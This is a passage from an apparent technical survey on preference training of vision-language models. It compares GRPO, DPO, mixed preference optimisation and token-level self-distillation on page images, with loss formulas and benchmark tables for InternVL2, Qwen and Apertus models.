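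Song and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The average benchmark score was 65.9 after GRPO and 62.8 after supervised fine-tuning, and the encoder's ImageNet accuracy was also higher after GRPO, at 53.9% compared with 52.0%. The training code they used is for a narrow task, drawing boxes around objects. Without a score for the original model, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from GRPO improving the model and how much from supervised fine-tuning harming it.

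### Mixed preference optimisation

Checkable answers can also supply pairs for DPO. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to train the InternVL2 models to reason step by step. The models wrote several solutions to each question that had a clear answer, and the researchers paired a solution that reached the stored answer, as the preferred response, with one that didn't. This gave about 2.5 million pairs.

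Another 750,000 pairs came from open-ended questions. The preferred answer was the model's own response, and the dispreferred answer kept the first half of that response but ended with text the model generated without the image as input.

When the researchers trained on large datasets with DPO alone, models could repeat themselves and fail to give sensible reasoning. Their remedy, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), combines three losses with separate weights $a$, $b$ and $c$:

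$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{qual}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}.$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is ordinary DPO. The quality loss judges each answer separately, using its implicit reward $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{qual}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(y^-)\big).$$

It pushes the preferred answer's reward above $\delta$ and the dispreferred answer's reward below it. The generation loss is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens:

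$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q).$$

The quality loss looks like a reward anchor, but $\delta$ is a moving average of past rewards, so it falls if the rewards of both answers fall. Suppose $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards of a pair. The quality loss then depends only on the margin, just as DPO does. For the two policies from the bus example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the losses are:

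| Loss | "red" 0.30, "blue" 0.15 | "red" 0.10, "blue" 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.626 | **0.585** |
| Quality, with $\delta$ halfway | 1.318 | **1.274** |
| Generation | **1.204** | 2.303 |

Bold marks the policy with the lower loss. Only the generation loss is lower for the policy that made "red" more probable. This fits Wang and colleagues' comparison of about ten preference losses. Models trained with DPO or its variants alone gained little or nothing from reasoning step by step, but all of them gained from it when the supervised term was added. Updating the reference model during training made step-by-step answers worse.

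The researchers also used MPO's preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning, to separate the effect of MPO from that of the answers themselves. Each cell shows accuracy when InternVL2-8B answered directly and when it reasoned first.

| Training | M3CoT | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 / 57.0 | 58.3 / 56.8 | 86.9 / 82.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.9 / 67.8 | 62.7 / 64.2 | 86.5 / 84.0 |
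| MPO | 77.2 / 79.2 | 64.5 / 67.0 | 87.0 / 88.1 |

Before MPO, reasoning before answering lowered the model's accuracy on all three tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each word after a correct text. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and more mistakes can build up in a long solution. After MPO, reasoning before answering raised accuracy on all three tests.

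MPO raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, by 8.7 points, from 58.3 to 67.0. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 64.2. MPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was much larger on M3CoT, but the training pairs included questions from that dataset. For the 76-billion-parameter model, MPO raised the score from 67.5 to 70.9 on MathVista and from 58.3 to 64.4 on MMMU, the test of specialist knowledge.

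In Song and colleagues' smaller test with 20,000 examples, the average was 59.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 61.0 after DPO and 61.5 after MPO. MPO's added losses seem to matter less in short training runs, where DPO has less time to damage the model's answers.

Yu and colleagues, who developed the rubric method, describe a simpler version of MPO that uses only the preference and generation losses. In their tests, training on pairs chosen by the final answer lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy on M3CoT, although such pairs had helped InternVL2-8B a great deal. Qwen3-VL started from a much higher level, so imperfect solutions labelled as preferred may have been more likely to make it worse.

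### Token-level distillation on text shown as images

DPO gives one label to a whole answer, while distillation can correct a model at every token. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on long texts turned into images of pages. Reading the images instead of the text took 2.5 times fewer tokens and about half the computing time, but Qwen3-VL-8B understood the images much less well.

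The same model can therefore act as its own teacher when it receives the text as text. For DPO, the preferred answer is the one it writes from the text, and the dispreferred answer is the one it writes from the page images. For token-level distillation, the model writes an answer from the images, and training then minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{page images}, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{text}, q, y_{<t})\big).$$

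This moves the next-token probabilities at every position towards those the model gives when it has the text. The answers are on-policy, so the model has to write new ones throughout training.

| Input and training | Retrieval | Reasoning | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no training | 99.2 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 55.6 |
| Page images, no training | 74.5 | 6.0 | 24.9 | 35.1 |
| Page images, DPO | 83.0 | 44.2 | 34.1 | 53.8 |
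| Page images, distillation | 89.3 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 54.0 |

Distillation was better at finding a specific fact in a long text, and DPO was better at reasoning and at recalling long conversations. Both methods did better than the text version on reasoning, so they must have taught the model something about these tasks as well as how to read the pages. The training data contained similar tasks with different facts.

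DPO used more than three times as much data as distillation to reach nearly the same total, scoring 53.8 with 100,000 examples, while distillation scored 54.0 with 30,000. With 30,000 examples, DPO scored only 50.3. With 10,000, distillation scored 49.9, supervised fine-tuning 45.4 and DPO 43.3. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking of DPO and supervised fine-tuning with small amounts of data. However, distillation takes more resources per example, and Liang and colleagues did not run it on 100,000 examples.

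Supervised fine-tuning was less reliable on other tests. Accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, was 40.9% before training, 36.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 47.1% after distillation and 48.2% after DPO.

This form of distillation requires the same content in a form the model handles better, such as text. An ordinary photograph has no equivalent text unless someone writes a very complete description.

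### DPO in released models

Developers often combine these methods in the models they release. Wang and colleagues released versions of InternVL2 trained with MPO, and Qwen2.5-VL was trained with DPO before its release.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe a longer sequence for Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss research institutions. It accepts text, images and sound, and comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After further pretraining, the stages are:

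1. supervised fine-tuning on text, images and sound, followed by a round with long inputs
2. reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on text and images
3. DPO, on text only
4. for the 8-billion-parameter model, a further stage of self-distillation on text, to train it to follow the project's published principles

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model used online pairs for DPO, and the larger one used both online and stored pairs. Both models are multimodal, but their DPO stage used no multimodal preference data. A tokenizer turns each image into tokens from the same vocabulary as the text, so one network processes both without a separate image encoder. DPO on text can therefore change how the model answers questions about images, but no pair in that stage penalises a statement that an image contradicts.
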